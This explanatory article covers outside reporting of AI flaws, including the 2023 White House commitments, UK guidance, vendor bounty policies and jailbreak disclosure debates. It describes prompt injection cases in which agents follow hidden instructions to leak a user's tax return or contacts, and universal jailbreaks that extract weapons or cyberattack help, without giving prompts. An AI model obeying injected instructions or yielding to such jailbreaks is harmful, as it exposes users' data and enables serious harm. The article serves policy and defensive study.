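# Outside reporting of flaws in generative AI models, and the 2023 White House voluntary commitments

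## What the companies promised in 2023, and the software practice it borrowed

Outside reporting of AI flaws means that people who do not work for an AI developer look for faults in its systems and tell the developer what they find. Most of it concerns generative models, which produce text, images or computer code on request and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A flaw, broadly defined, is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that could allow a breach of a safety, security or other stated policy. When a flaw leads to harm, loss or an actual breach, people in the field call the event an incident.

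In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. In the fourth, they promised to reward outsiders who discover and report weaknesses. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The drafters borrowed the idea of rewarding outsiders from software security, where companies have paid them for bug reports since the 1990s, and also borrowed most of that field's vocabulary.

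### Reporting a flaw in ordinary software

A security vulnerability is a weakness in software or infrastructure that lets someone reach data, accounts or functions they should not reach. The first person to notice one is often an outside researcher, also called a third party, who tests a system without working for its developer. If she keeps quiet, the weakness stays. If she publishes it immediately, attackers learn of it on the same day as the company's engineers. If she reports it to the company, its lawyers may treat her as an attacker.

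Companies deal with this by publishing rules in advance. A vulnerability disclosure programme provides a channel and rules for reporting flaws, without payment. A bug bounty adds payment for valid reports, usually more for worse flaws. Either can follow the timetable of coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer first, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. The White House drafters used its older name, responsible disclosure.

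In a hypothetical case, hundreds of clinics use the same appointment program, and a researcher, testing with two accounts of her own, finds that one patient can open another's letters. She stops testing and uses the form on the developer's disclosure page to report the program's version, the two accounts and what each could see. Two days later an engineer repeats her steps and gets the same result. This is part of triage, in which the recipient of a report decides whether it is in scope, whether anyone can reproduce it, and who must act. The program never checked who owned a letter before displaying it, so a programmer adds the check and the developer ships an update in the third week. The researcher tries again and can no longer open the other account's letter. If the developer runs a bounty, it pays her now. On day ninety, the date the two sides agreed at the start, she publishes an account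 of the flaw and the developer publishes an advisory, so clinics that put off the update can learn why it is urgent.

According to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of safety practices for AI companies, the researcher notifies the organisation of a problem, publication often follows after some delay, and the prospect of publication gives the organisation a reason to deal with the problem.

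The invented case also went smoothly because the fault occurred every time, the missing check belonged in one identifiable place in the code, and nobody at the company argued that patients should be able to see each other's letters.

### Why generative models strain the practice

AI products contain ordinary software, which can have ordinary security vulnerabilities, such as a chatbot login page that leaks passwords. A model flaw is a problem with the model's behavior. One type is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should have prevented. Another is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator.

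Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it answers the way they want, so when a refusal fails there is often no line of code to patch. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the model further, add a separate filter, or change the model's standing instructions. Any of these may make the bad output rarer, but it is much harder to show that the output has become impossible, because a reworded request may still get through. A filter broad enough to catch every rewording will also block legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

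Chance makes a reported flaw harder for an engineer to check. A model usually picks each piece of its answer by drawing from a set of probabilities, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, an engineer who makes five independent attempts has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report. After a fix, the engineer would need 29 clean attempts in a row to bring the chance of missing a jailbreak that still works one time in ten below 5%.

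The UK Government concluded in 2023 that companies could not straightforwardly apply the bug bounty to model flaws. Developers may not know how to fix such a flaw once they hear of it, which weakens the case for publishing it, and they may find it especially hard to specify in advance what counts as one. A health chatbot that gives patients wrong information might have a reportable flaw or might just be a poor chatbot. (The UK Government put that example on its list of things worth reporting.)

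The doubt about publication is the more damaging of these because coordinated disclosure depends on the deadline. If no fix exists on day ninety, publication gives attackers the method, but if the researcher agrees to stay silent, the developer loses its reason to hurry. The UK Government leaned towards silence, saying that public reporting "may not be justified" where a fix would take very long or is impossible.

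Newer models can still be jailbroken. In 2026 AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, which the article called OpenAI's flagship, to help with cyberattacks. It also described research that combined simple, already public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, in two of four frontier models. One of the article's authors did that research, so it isn't independent of the article's argument for better reporting channels. But the finding fits what the UK Government had written three years earlier, that users keep finding jailbreaks while developers keep patching.

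Some developers now run several channels for reporting flaws. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, lists a disclosure policy with a form for security vulnerabilities, and paid bounties run through the platform HackerOne. The bounties cover both security vulnerabilities and Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for forbidden material. Users can also send jailbreaks and other safety concerns to an email address. A researcher who finds a jailbreak has to work out whether to submit it for a bounty or email it.

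### The fourth commitment, word by word

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the original wording of the eight commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust. The fourth, headed "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", is under security, next to a promise to guard unreleased model weights. The text below the heading acknowledges that AI systems may still have weaknesses after robust red-teaming, which is deliberate testing by people who act as attackers.

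The signatories commit to setting up bounties, contests, or prizes for AI systems within the commitments' scope, "to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors". They may instead include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs.

A company can keep the promise in four ways, which differ a lot in what they offer researchers. A bounty can stay open all year, but a contest can last a weekend, and the promise doesn't guarantee that someone who finds a flaw when no contest is running will have anywhere to send it. The wording also allows a prize to go to a single winner or to the best paper on the subject.

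Adding AI to an existing bounty is the easy option for a large software company, which already has the staff, payment system and rules. It may also be the weakest option, because the phrase about unsafe behaviours grammatically applies only to the new bounties, contests and prizes. A company that adds its chatbot to an old programme and still pays only for reports of leaks and break-ins has arguably done what the words require, without accepting any reports about the model's behaviour. The heading mentions "issues and vulnerabilities", which suggests a broader reading, but it doesn't commit the companies to anything specific.

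The commitments left large gaps. The companies set no deadline for opening a programme or for answering a report. They did not promise to fix what researchers found, so a company could pay for a report of a jailbreak and leave the model unchanged. They offered researchers no legal protection, although probing a model may break its terms of use. They did not say whether researchers could publish their findings after a fix, or if no fix came. They also did not promise to tell the public how many reports they received or what happened to them.

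Two related commitments partly address the same issue. The sixth commits companies to publishing reports on significant new models, including the results of adversarial testing relevant to whether a model is fit for release. It does not mention flaws that outsiders report later. The second commits companies to establishing or joining a forum that "can facilitate" the sharing of information about attempts to get round safeguards, but it does not require them to pass on any particular flaw.

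The White House described the promise more generously to the press. In its 21 July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities", on the grounds that a robust reporting mechanism allows people to find and fix problems quickly. The White House repeated this in its September fact sheet. The full text of the commitment does not guarantee the standing channel or the prompt repairs that someone who read only the fact sheets would expect.

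The parties also did not appoint anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments. On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They quoted James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who said that many tech companies historically do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

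The vagueness became a problem two years later, when Wang, Huang and colleagues set out to score the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found no criteria in the commitments for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to write their own yes-or-no tests. For the fourth commitment, they tested whether a company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it had added AI systems to an existing bounty. The commitment joined these options with "or", so a company could meet it and still fail one of the tests.

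### Who signed, and when

| Round | Signatories | Models in scope |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | More powerful than the industry frontier of the day |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | More powerful than the signatory's own best model |
| July 2024 | Apple | The announcement does not specify |

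The sixteen companies are in different businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic train large models and sell access to them. Nvidia is best known for chips, Palantir for data-analysis software, and Scale AI for preparing the data on which other companies train. Wang and colleagues objected that the White House had sought the same promises from companies at different places in the supply chain, so that some firms that largely do not develop models pledged to protect model weights. The September drafters had seen this problem and added a sentence recognising that AI companies have different responsibilities depending on their role, but did not work out what any role entails.

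Apple's accession is the least documented of the three. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) mostly covers the work of federal agencies. It includes little about Apple beyond the news that the company had signed, and does not specify which of the two scope clauses Apple accepted.

### Which models the promise covers

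The phrase "systems within scope" refers to a short clause near the top of the document. Wherever the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), keeps the fourth commitment word for word but changes the comparison, so that a model has to be more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company".

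Suppose a single score could measure a model's power, and the world's best model scores 100 while a signatory's own best scores 60. If the company releases a new model that scores 70, the model is exempt under the July wording but covered under the September wording. A small, cheap model that scores 50 is exempt under both, even if most of the company's customers end up using it. The two thresholds are the same for a company that already has the world's best model, and the September wording is stricter for every other company.

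Read literally, the July text exempts every model that was on the market when the companies signed, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed this out three days after the announcement (CNAS, 2023). It added that the commitments seemed to leave out narrower systems that lack GPT-4's breadth. Such a system can be very good at one dangerous task without being "overall" powerful.

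The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, and the exemption shrinks each year as ordinary new models surpass that level. The list of named models favours this reading. If "current" means the time of each release, the threshold rises with the industry, and a company whose models always trail the leader's never has one covered by the July commitments. A more extreme version of the second reading would drop a model from scope when a rival surpasses it. It is hard to believe anyone intended that, since it would end the reward for reporting the model's flaws while millions of people were still using it.

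Companies can either create new bounties, contests or prizes for systems "within scope" or extend an existing bounty to "AI systems". Read alone, the second option could cover every AI product a company sells. But because the company chooses between them, a signatory with no model above the threshold can pick the first, which then requires nothing of it. The September wording has another gap, because a company that has never produced a generative model has no best model to measure against.

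The document named no test for overall power and nobody to apply one, so an outside researcher could not have told from it whether a given model was covered. The most likely explanation is that the drafters had the first commitment in mind when they wrote the clause. A threshold set at the frontier suits testing before release, because nobody has yet measured the dangers of the most capable new models, and CNAS agreed that these were an important category to regulate. The threshold is a poor fit for flaw reporting because outsiders find flaws in the products they can use, all of which were exempt on the day of signing.

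### How long the promise lasts

The commitments have no expiry date. The companies say only that they "intend" them to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", a clause that appears in both the July and September texts. The eight commitments cover different subjects, and the drafters did not explain whether a law on one subject would release the companies from that commitment or from all eight. They also did not specify whose regulations count, which matters more now that there are state and European laws.

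At the time, the administration expected federal action to follow soon. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in September 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI the next month. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the White House had known voluntary pledges would not be enough and had issued the order for that reason. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the repeal did not undo the commitments. These were the companies' own promises, without legal force, and all the signatories but Apple had made them before the order existed.

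It is harder to tell what a surviving voluntary promise amounts to. In early 2025 Anthropic deleted several of the 2023 commitments from its Transparency Hub, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, which cited findings by The Midas Project, a watchdog group. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic does have reporting channels, and the hub's entry on them, as updated in July 2026, names two related commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the Trusted Tech Alliance. The entry does not link the channels to the White House commitments.

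In September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies, five of which had signed the 2023 commitments. Sanger observed that it closely echoed the Biden agreement. Because the new accord is voluntary, it is not a regulation, so under the 2023 clause it does not end the earlier commitments.

### What the UK government asked for in 2023

In September 2023 the UK Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. All six had signed the White House commitments in July, counting Google DeepMind as Google.

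On the same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described nine practices that readers could compare with what the companies had written. The government had asked the companies to publish a policy, and the nine practices showed what a good one might contain, but it said explicitly that it was not mandating any of them.

One of the nine practices is a reporting structure for vulnerabilities, and here the UK Government addressed matters the White House had left out. It proposed a process that could take reports on any class of model flaw, and listed eight, from jailbreaks and prompt injection to bias and poor performance. It wanted the process to be clear, easy to use and open to public view, and called it "crucial" that the policies "function effectively". It suggested that companies establish in advance, and publish, how they would decide whom to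 tell about a flaw. Under its proposals, companies should also have a way to inform government authorities, law enforcement and other affected organisations, particularly where publication might increase the danger, and should share general lessons from their reporting programmes with the public.

Legal protection appears in a different chapter, on security controls, where the UK Government proposed that companies give security researchers a way to report vulnerabilities "and receive legal safe harbour for doing so". A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban a researcher who tests in good faith under stated rules. This proposal is about product security, and the chapter on model flaws contains no equivalent. A company could therefore follow both chapters fully and protect a researcher who finds a leaking database but not one who finds a jailbreak.

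| | White House, fourth commitment | UK Government, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for outsiders | Bounty, contest, prize, or AI added to an existing bounty | Incentives in general, with doubts about bounties for model flaws |
| Public channel that works | Not required | Yes, for model flaws |
| Legal safe harbour | None | Yes, for security researchers |
| Sharing what researchers find | Not covered | Disclosure protocols, notice to authorities, general lessons for the public |
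| Deadline for a fix | None | None |
| Legal force | None | None |

The six companies that answered in London had received two rather different requests within four months. A company could keep its word to the White House by holding a single prize contest, even if it had no address for reports during the rest of the year, but it would miss most of what the British described. A well-run inbox and a safe harbour, with no money on offer, would meet most of the British request but not the White House commitment.

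## Which model flaws companies accept reports about

The White House let each signatory decide which flaws to accept reports about, and the UK Government's list of eight kinds of model flaw was not binding. Companies with written rules on AI flaws nearly always accept reports that someone can access another customer's data. They are much less willing to accept reports that a model gave dangerous advice or made something up.

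### Flaws, hazards and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that they differed widely in which problems they accept. Part of the difficulty is that different professions use different words for the same thing. The paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and the difference is mostly that safety engineers use the first term and security specialists the second. "Flaw" covers all of these, whether or not anyone meant harm.

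Companies tend to use "vulnerability" to mean only security vulnerabilities. Reporting forms often conflate whether a flaw has hurt anyone yet with whether it lies in the model or in the software around it. OpenAI has a form for reporting content, which Longpre and colleagues classify as a channel for safety incidents, and a bounty page for vulnerabilities on the platform Bugcrowd. If a researcher gets a model to give weapons advice in a test, nobody has been hurt, so she has no incident to report, and a security team may tell her that the flaw isn't a vulnerability either.

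### Four cases

Google (2023) was early to publish a table of the AI flaws it would and would not accept reports about, and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the full version. In October 2025 the company opened a separate programme for AI products, which accepts and rejects reports about much the same flaws. Four invented cases illustrate the distinction.

Suppose a chatbot's history page shows one customer another customer's conversations. This is a security vulnerability in the website, not in the model, because the website failed to check which customer was requesting the page. It is also an incident once a stranger has read something private. A typical bounty policy accepts reports of this kind, and even one written before chatbots existed would cover them.

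Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and file storage, reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends its user's tax return to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, exploits a model flaw, because the model followed instructions in text that it should only have read. But a typical policy accepts the report because the attack leaked data. Google's rules cover injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets.

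Press coverage of Google's 2025 programme is unclear about whether it accepts reports of prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both reported that prompt injections were out of scope. But SecurityWeek also said the programme covers attacks that alter a victim's data or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and Longpre and colleagues count three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope. Google probably judges an injection by its result, treating it as a leak if the agent sends away a file and as a content problem if the model only says something odd.

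Google excludes reports of prohibited content that people generate "in your own session", with jailbreaks as its example, and many other companies' policies either exclude jailbreaks or do not mention them. A user who talks a model into giving step-by-step weapons advice is the attacker but has not entered anyone else's account, and the possible victims may never have used the product. Google also excludes harmful answers that are already available online, so a company that accepted jailbreaks but had the same rule could reject this one if a search engine would have given the same advice.

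The last case is a biased or false answer. For example, a recruitment tool ranks one of two equally qualified applicants lower because of her name, or a chatbot invents a court ruling. Often nobody has attacked the model, and it can be hard to say which rule the answer broke. Google sends reports of both factual errors and jailbreaks to a separate channel for content. If an employer turns the applicant away, or a lawyer cites the ruling in court, the flaw has become an incident, but a typical bounty program still excludes it.

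Google also judges other techniques by their results. Getting a model to recite its training data is in scope only if the data are sensitive and not public. Extracting the hidden instructions that a product gives its model counts only if those instructions contain sensitive information. Stealing a confidential model counts if the researcher obtains its exact architecture or weights. In each of these cases, the harm falls on another customer or on Google. A jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a model harms neither directly, which largely explains why it fits so badly into rules like these.

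### A survey of 264 vendors

Google's rules are more detailed than most companies'. The best evidence on the wider industry comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), in which three University of Edinburgh researchers studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the title from Google's rules, and published the revised paper at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference.

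They began with product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and grouped the products by company. The resulting list included firms that build large models, AI applications or tools for training models, but not firms that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched the bounty platforms, the company's own site, general search engines and a standard file where websites list a security contact. They found 168 policy documents.

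Only 48 vendors explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages, each containing one idea, and two researchers independently coded a random 100. Their agreement was high, at 0.816 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One researcher then coded the other 322, so most of the classification depends on one person's judgement.

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, and the remaining 21 gave only a contact address. Forty-eight vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks. Companies that supply models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, though Piao and colleagues point out that attackers may find these products harder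 to reach than a public chatbot.

They then counted how often policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. The table gives six of their 18 types.

| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
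| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a false answer given as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts work out to 14% for hallucination and 45% for harmful output, but the paper's opening summary gives 17% for hallucination, and one later passage gives 42% for harmful output.

These percentages are easy to misread because only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks. A single vendor changing its policy would move the acceptance rate by nine percentage points. Only three of the 264 vendors, about 1%, promise in writing to accept jailbreak reports, but very few refuse in writing either. More than 250 have no stated position on jailbreaks, so a researcher can find out whether they would accept a report only by submitting one.

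The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates because it follows a clear pattern. Policies almost always accept reports of a flaw when they describe it by the security property it breaks, such as access to data or the integrity of a system (29 of 32 mentions). They accept reports less often when they name a trick, and less often still when they name a kind of bad answer. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept reports of model extraction so readily because their own intellectual property is at stake. Some companies do accept reports of the flaws that most policies don't. Skyscanner, a travel search company, for example, invites researchers to test its AI for bias and supplies an example query.

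### Three postures

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. They call 46 of them proactive, 115 silent and 103 restrictive.

The proactive vendors tell researchers clearly where to report AI flaws, but they don't necessarily accept every kind. Google, for example, rejects reports of jailbreaks. Nine vendors, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in some detail which reports they want. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or types of flaw to an existing list. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, exclude AI issues from their formal programmes and accept reports through a form or email address without paying for them.

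Silent vendors are those whose policies do not mention AI. Of these, 49 host their policy on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The submission forms on these platforms now include categories for AI flaws, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the vendor wants it. A silent vendor may still accept reports of AI flaws. For example, the policy at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does not mention AI flaws, but the company has patched a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code through its agent.

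The restrictive label is misleading, since 96 of the 103 vendors in that group have no channel for any kind of report. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. One is the travel site Tripadvisor, whose exclusion from December 2018 is the earliest mention of AI that the researchers found in any vendor's policy. Another is the Brazilian bank Nubank, which describes its exclusion as temporary. The numbers don't quite add up, because 46 proactive vendors and seven refusals make 53, but the paper counts only 48 vendors as mentioning AI flaws. The mismatch may arise because some of the refusals exclude a product without naming a type of flaw.

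### Reported harms and accepted flaws

Piao and colleagues compared these policies with about 320 incidents involving 47 vendors. They started with 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which journalists, researchers and users contribute, then removed duplicates and incidents they could not link to vendors in their sample.

Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misjudge them) get a lot of attention in policies at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but accounted for less than 10% of incidents. OpenAI was named in 26% of misinformation incidents, more than any other company, and its policy placed such issues strictly out of scope.

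This is a real mismatch, but the database probably exaggerates it. Journalists are less likely to notice a stolen model or a data leak that a company fixed quietly than a chatbot that libels a politician, a bias the researchers acknowledge. The comparison also can't show that a bounty would have prevented the harms. A vendor may already know that its chatbot makes things up, in which case another report of a false answer adds little. Piao and colleagues therefore recommend that vendors track content problems through dedicated safety reporting and usage monitoring, and don't ask them to put these problems in scope.

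### What the large developers take now

The Edinburgh team's record of policy changes ends in August 2025. In an AI Frontiers article a year later, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave described the position of five large developers. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave heads the nonprofit FAR.AI.

| Developer | What the main programme accepts | Where a jailbreak goes |
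|---|---|---|
| Google | Attacks that alter or leak a victim's data or steal a model | Feedback buttons in the product |
| OpenAI | Security vulnerabilities | A separate programme for some weapons advice, by application |
| Anthropic | Security vulnerabilities | A separate programme for some weapons advice, by application; an open channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5; an email address for others |
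| Meta | Mainly traditional security flaws | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Mainly traditional security flaws | A safety email address |

The weapons in question are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic's channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks is open to anyone but does not pay for reports. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model because of concern about its hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure, more than any difference in danger, explains why cyberattack jailbreaks have an open channel and biological ones do not.

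Microsoft publishes a table that defines common types of AI flaw in some detail and grades them by severity. Piao and colleagues found that the company had revised its rules on AI more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust how it grades and pays for reports.

### The case for turning jailbreaks away

Google has explained more fully than the other companies why it excludes jailbreaks. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024), it conceded that jailbreaks have real negative effects and that researchers had repeatedly asked it to accept reports of them, but gave three reasons for declining.

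Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, so it is hard to assess how much harm a given one does to users. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Google pays the first person to report a bug, and in ordinary software two reports describe the same bug if one repair fixes both. But a researcher could reword one jailbreak many times, and Google would have to decide whether each version earned a separate reward. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, and eliminating them all may be impossible.

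OpenAI made a similar argument in the policy that Piao and colleagues studied. It called model problems unsuitable for a bounty because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and because solving them usually takes substantial research. Few other vendors gave this reason for excluding AI flaws. The researchers found that eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited problems with reproducing the flaw, and only two said they couldn't patch it.

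Google kept the exclusion when it opened its AI programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek quoted its view that a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because the programme exists to bring in security and abuse reports. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quoted its request that researchers continue to report jailbreaks through feedback tools in the product. One practical argument for this is that a useful report needs to include the model, the context and other technical details, and Google had found that even a clear video of bad behaviour was sometimes not enough for its staff to reproduce the problem.

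Accepting jailbreak reports could also bring companies more reports than they can read. Google said in *Expanding Transparency* that it was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report had become three times as long, as researchers used AI agents to find and write up flaws. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. Google explained, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), that most of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and a program can generate attempts all day, so it is reasonable to expect that jailbreak reports would be even harder to keep up with.

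But the evidence for that expectation is indirect. The frozen bounty covered ordinary software, so excluding jailbreaks did not protect Google from the flood of reports. In the first year of its AI rewards, Google received just over 140 reports, fewer than three a week. About one in six led a product team to change something, close to the rate across its other programmes.

### The reply

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that fixes don't have to take a long time, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, the infinite number of possible wordings matters less, because many of them share a trick, and one good report could help a developer block others that use it. A company could also treat two jailbreaks as duplicates if one defence stops both.

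They give no figures for how well such defences work against new tricks, or how many legitimate requests the defences block. The research on universal jailbreaks in their article suggests that there may be many classes of jailbreak to block. Google's claim that *fully* mitigating jailbreaks may be impossible can be true even if individual classes are quick to block. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a jailbreak is worth reporting when the fix would only be partial.

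Google's own practice supports its critics on that question. Google's abuse programme exists for problems that have no single fix. Google explains in its rules that these risks are often part of a feature it wants to keep, so it looks for protections that limit misuse at scale. The programme accepts a technique for flooding Google Maps with fake reviews, but not a report that one business has suspicious ratings. A company could draw the same line for model flaws by accepting reports of universal jailbreaks and directing reports of single bad answers to the feedback button. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something close to this for weapons advice, which is hard to reconcile with the view that jailbreaks don't suit a bounty.

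Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools. The thumbs-down button let them label a response as unsafe or as a harmful action, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the report. A second form, for content that is illegal in the user's country, carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither tool let them describe a method, because both attach to a particular response. The trial was informal and both testers had a position to defend, but anyone with an account can repeat it.

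The feedback buttons are suitable for reporting a court ruling that the model made up, since the response is the whole problem and the developer mainly needs to know how often it happens. They are less useful for reporting a universal jailbreak, because the developer would see one alarming answer among many complaints and wouldn't learn that the same trick works on hundreds of other subjects.

People can describe a method in an email, but providing an address doesn't ensure that anyone reads the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the xAI address, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response, according to AI Frontiers.

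He and Gleave suspect that legal caution contributes to such silence. If a company records a danger in its model, a future plaintiff could use that record to show negligence, so the company may prefer not to acknowledge the report. Liability is not among the reasons for exclusion that Piao and colleagues collected, but a company worried about it would be unlikely to say so in a public policy.

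## What a report contains and how a developer checks it

A company that accepts reports of model flaws needs its engineers to be able to reproduce the problem from each report. In a hypothetical case, a researcher tests an assistant that reads and answers email. She sends a message with hidden instructions from one of her accounts to another, and the assistant forwards the second account's contact list to the first. This is a prompt injection that leaks data, so a typical policy covers it. But when she sends the same message again, the assistant only summarizes it. She tries 50 times in all, starting a new session each time, and the contact list leaks in seven of them.

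Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard report for AI flaws. As Longpre and Appel describe it in their summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the researcher names the system, gives the times of her tests, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates, and adds tags that help the developer set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's output, she should also say how often the bad output appears. When Longpre and a different team consulted recipients of reports for FLARE-AI, a reporting system released in 2026, the recipients also wanted to know how the researcher reached the model and whether the flaw was already public.

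### What each field is for

The system and version named in a report determine which team gets it and what its engineers test. A product name is rarely specific enough. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes. People use it on a website, inside other companies' products, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

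The access route helps the developer decide whether the fault is its own. If another company built the email assistant on the developer's model, that company may have given the assistant permission to forward contact lists, and may be able to revoke that permission the same day.

A researcher can fill in both fields correctly and still not know exactly what she tested. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel checked 200 flaw reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the hacking conference DEF CON. The panel discovered that the link between OLMo and its separate safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. Many of the reports reflected this setting, which the participants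 could not see.

Engineers can use the times of the tests to find the sessions in their logs and work out which version was running. The description should cover what the assistant did and what it should have done, since the correct behavior is often less obvious to the recipient than to the researcher.

The recipient uses the policy field to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw. In the email case, the researcher can cite a rule against sharing a user's data without permission. If she can't find a rule that the behaviour breaks, the developer may reply that the product is working as intended. The FLARE-AI team originally labelled this field "policy violations", but changed it to "potential policy violations" after hearing that the first label sounded like a request for reporters to admit wrongdoing.

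The steps to reproduce let an engineer check whether the report is true. For a model flaw, they need to include the exact input, the settings, and a record of every attempt, including the ones where the flaw did not appear. The software at DEF CON logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't submit only the attempts that supported their case. The panel still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

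McGregor and colleagues call a flaw report a scientific argument and compare judging one to a small peer review. The panel did the easiest checks first and returned most reports at that stage because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common reason was that a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure without showing that the failure was systematic. A model whose answers vary by chance will sometimes produce such an example.

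The impact field says who would be harmed and how, and helps the developer decide what to work on first. Academic researchers told the FLARE-AI team that a subtle piece of misinformation can look minor to one user and become serious across millions, so the form now asks about harm to individuals and to society separately. (Developers have their own severity scales, which differ a good deal.)

If the flaw is already public, attackers can read about it, so the developer may have to add a temporary block before it understands the cause. Coordinating bodies and recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that knowing whether a flaw was public was critical for triage.

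### Seven successes in fifty tries

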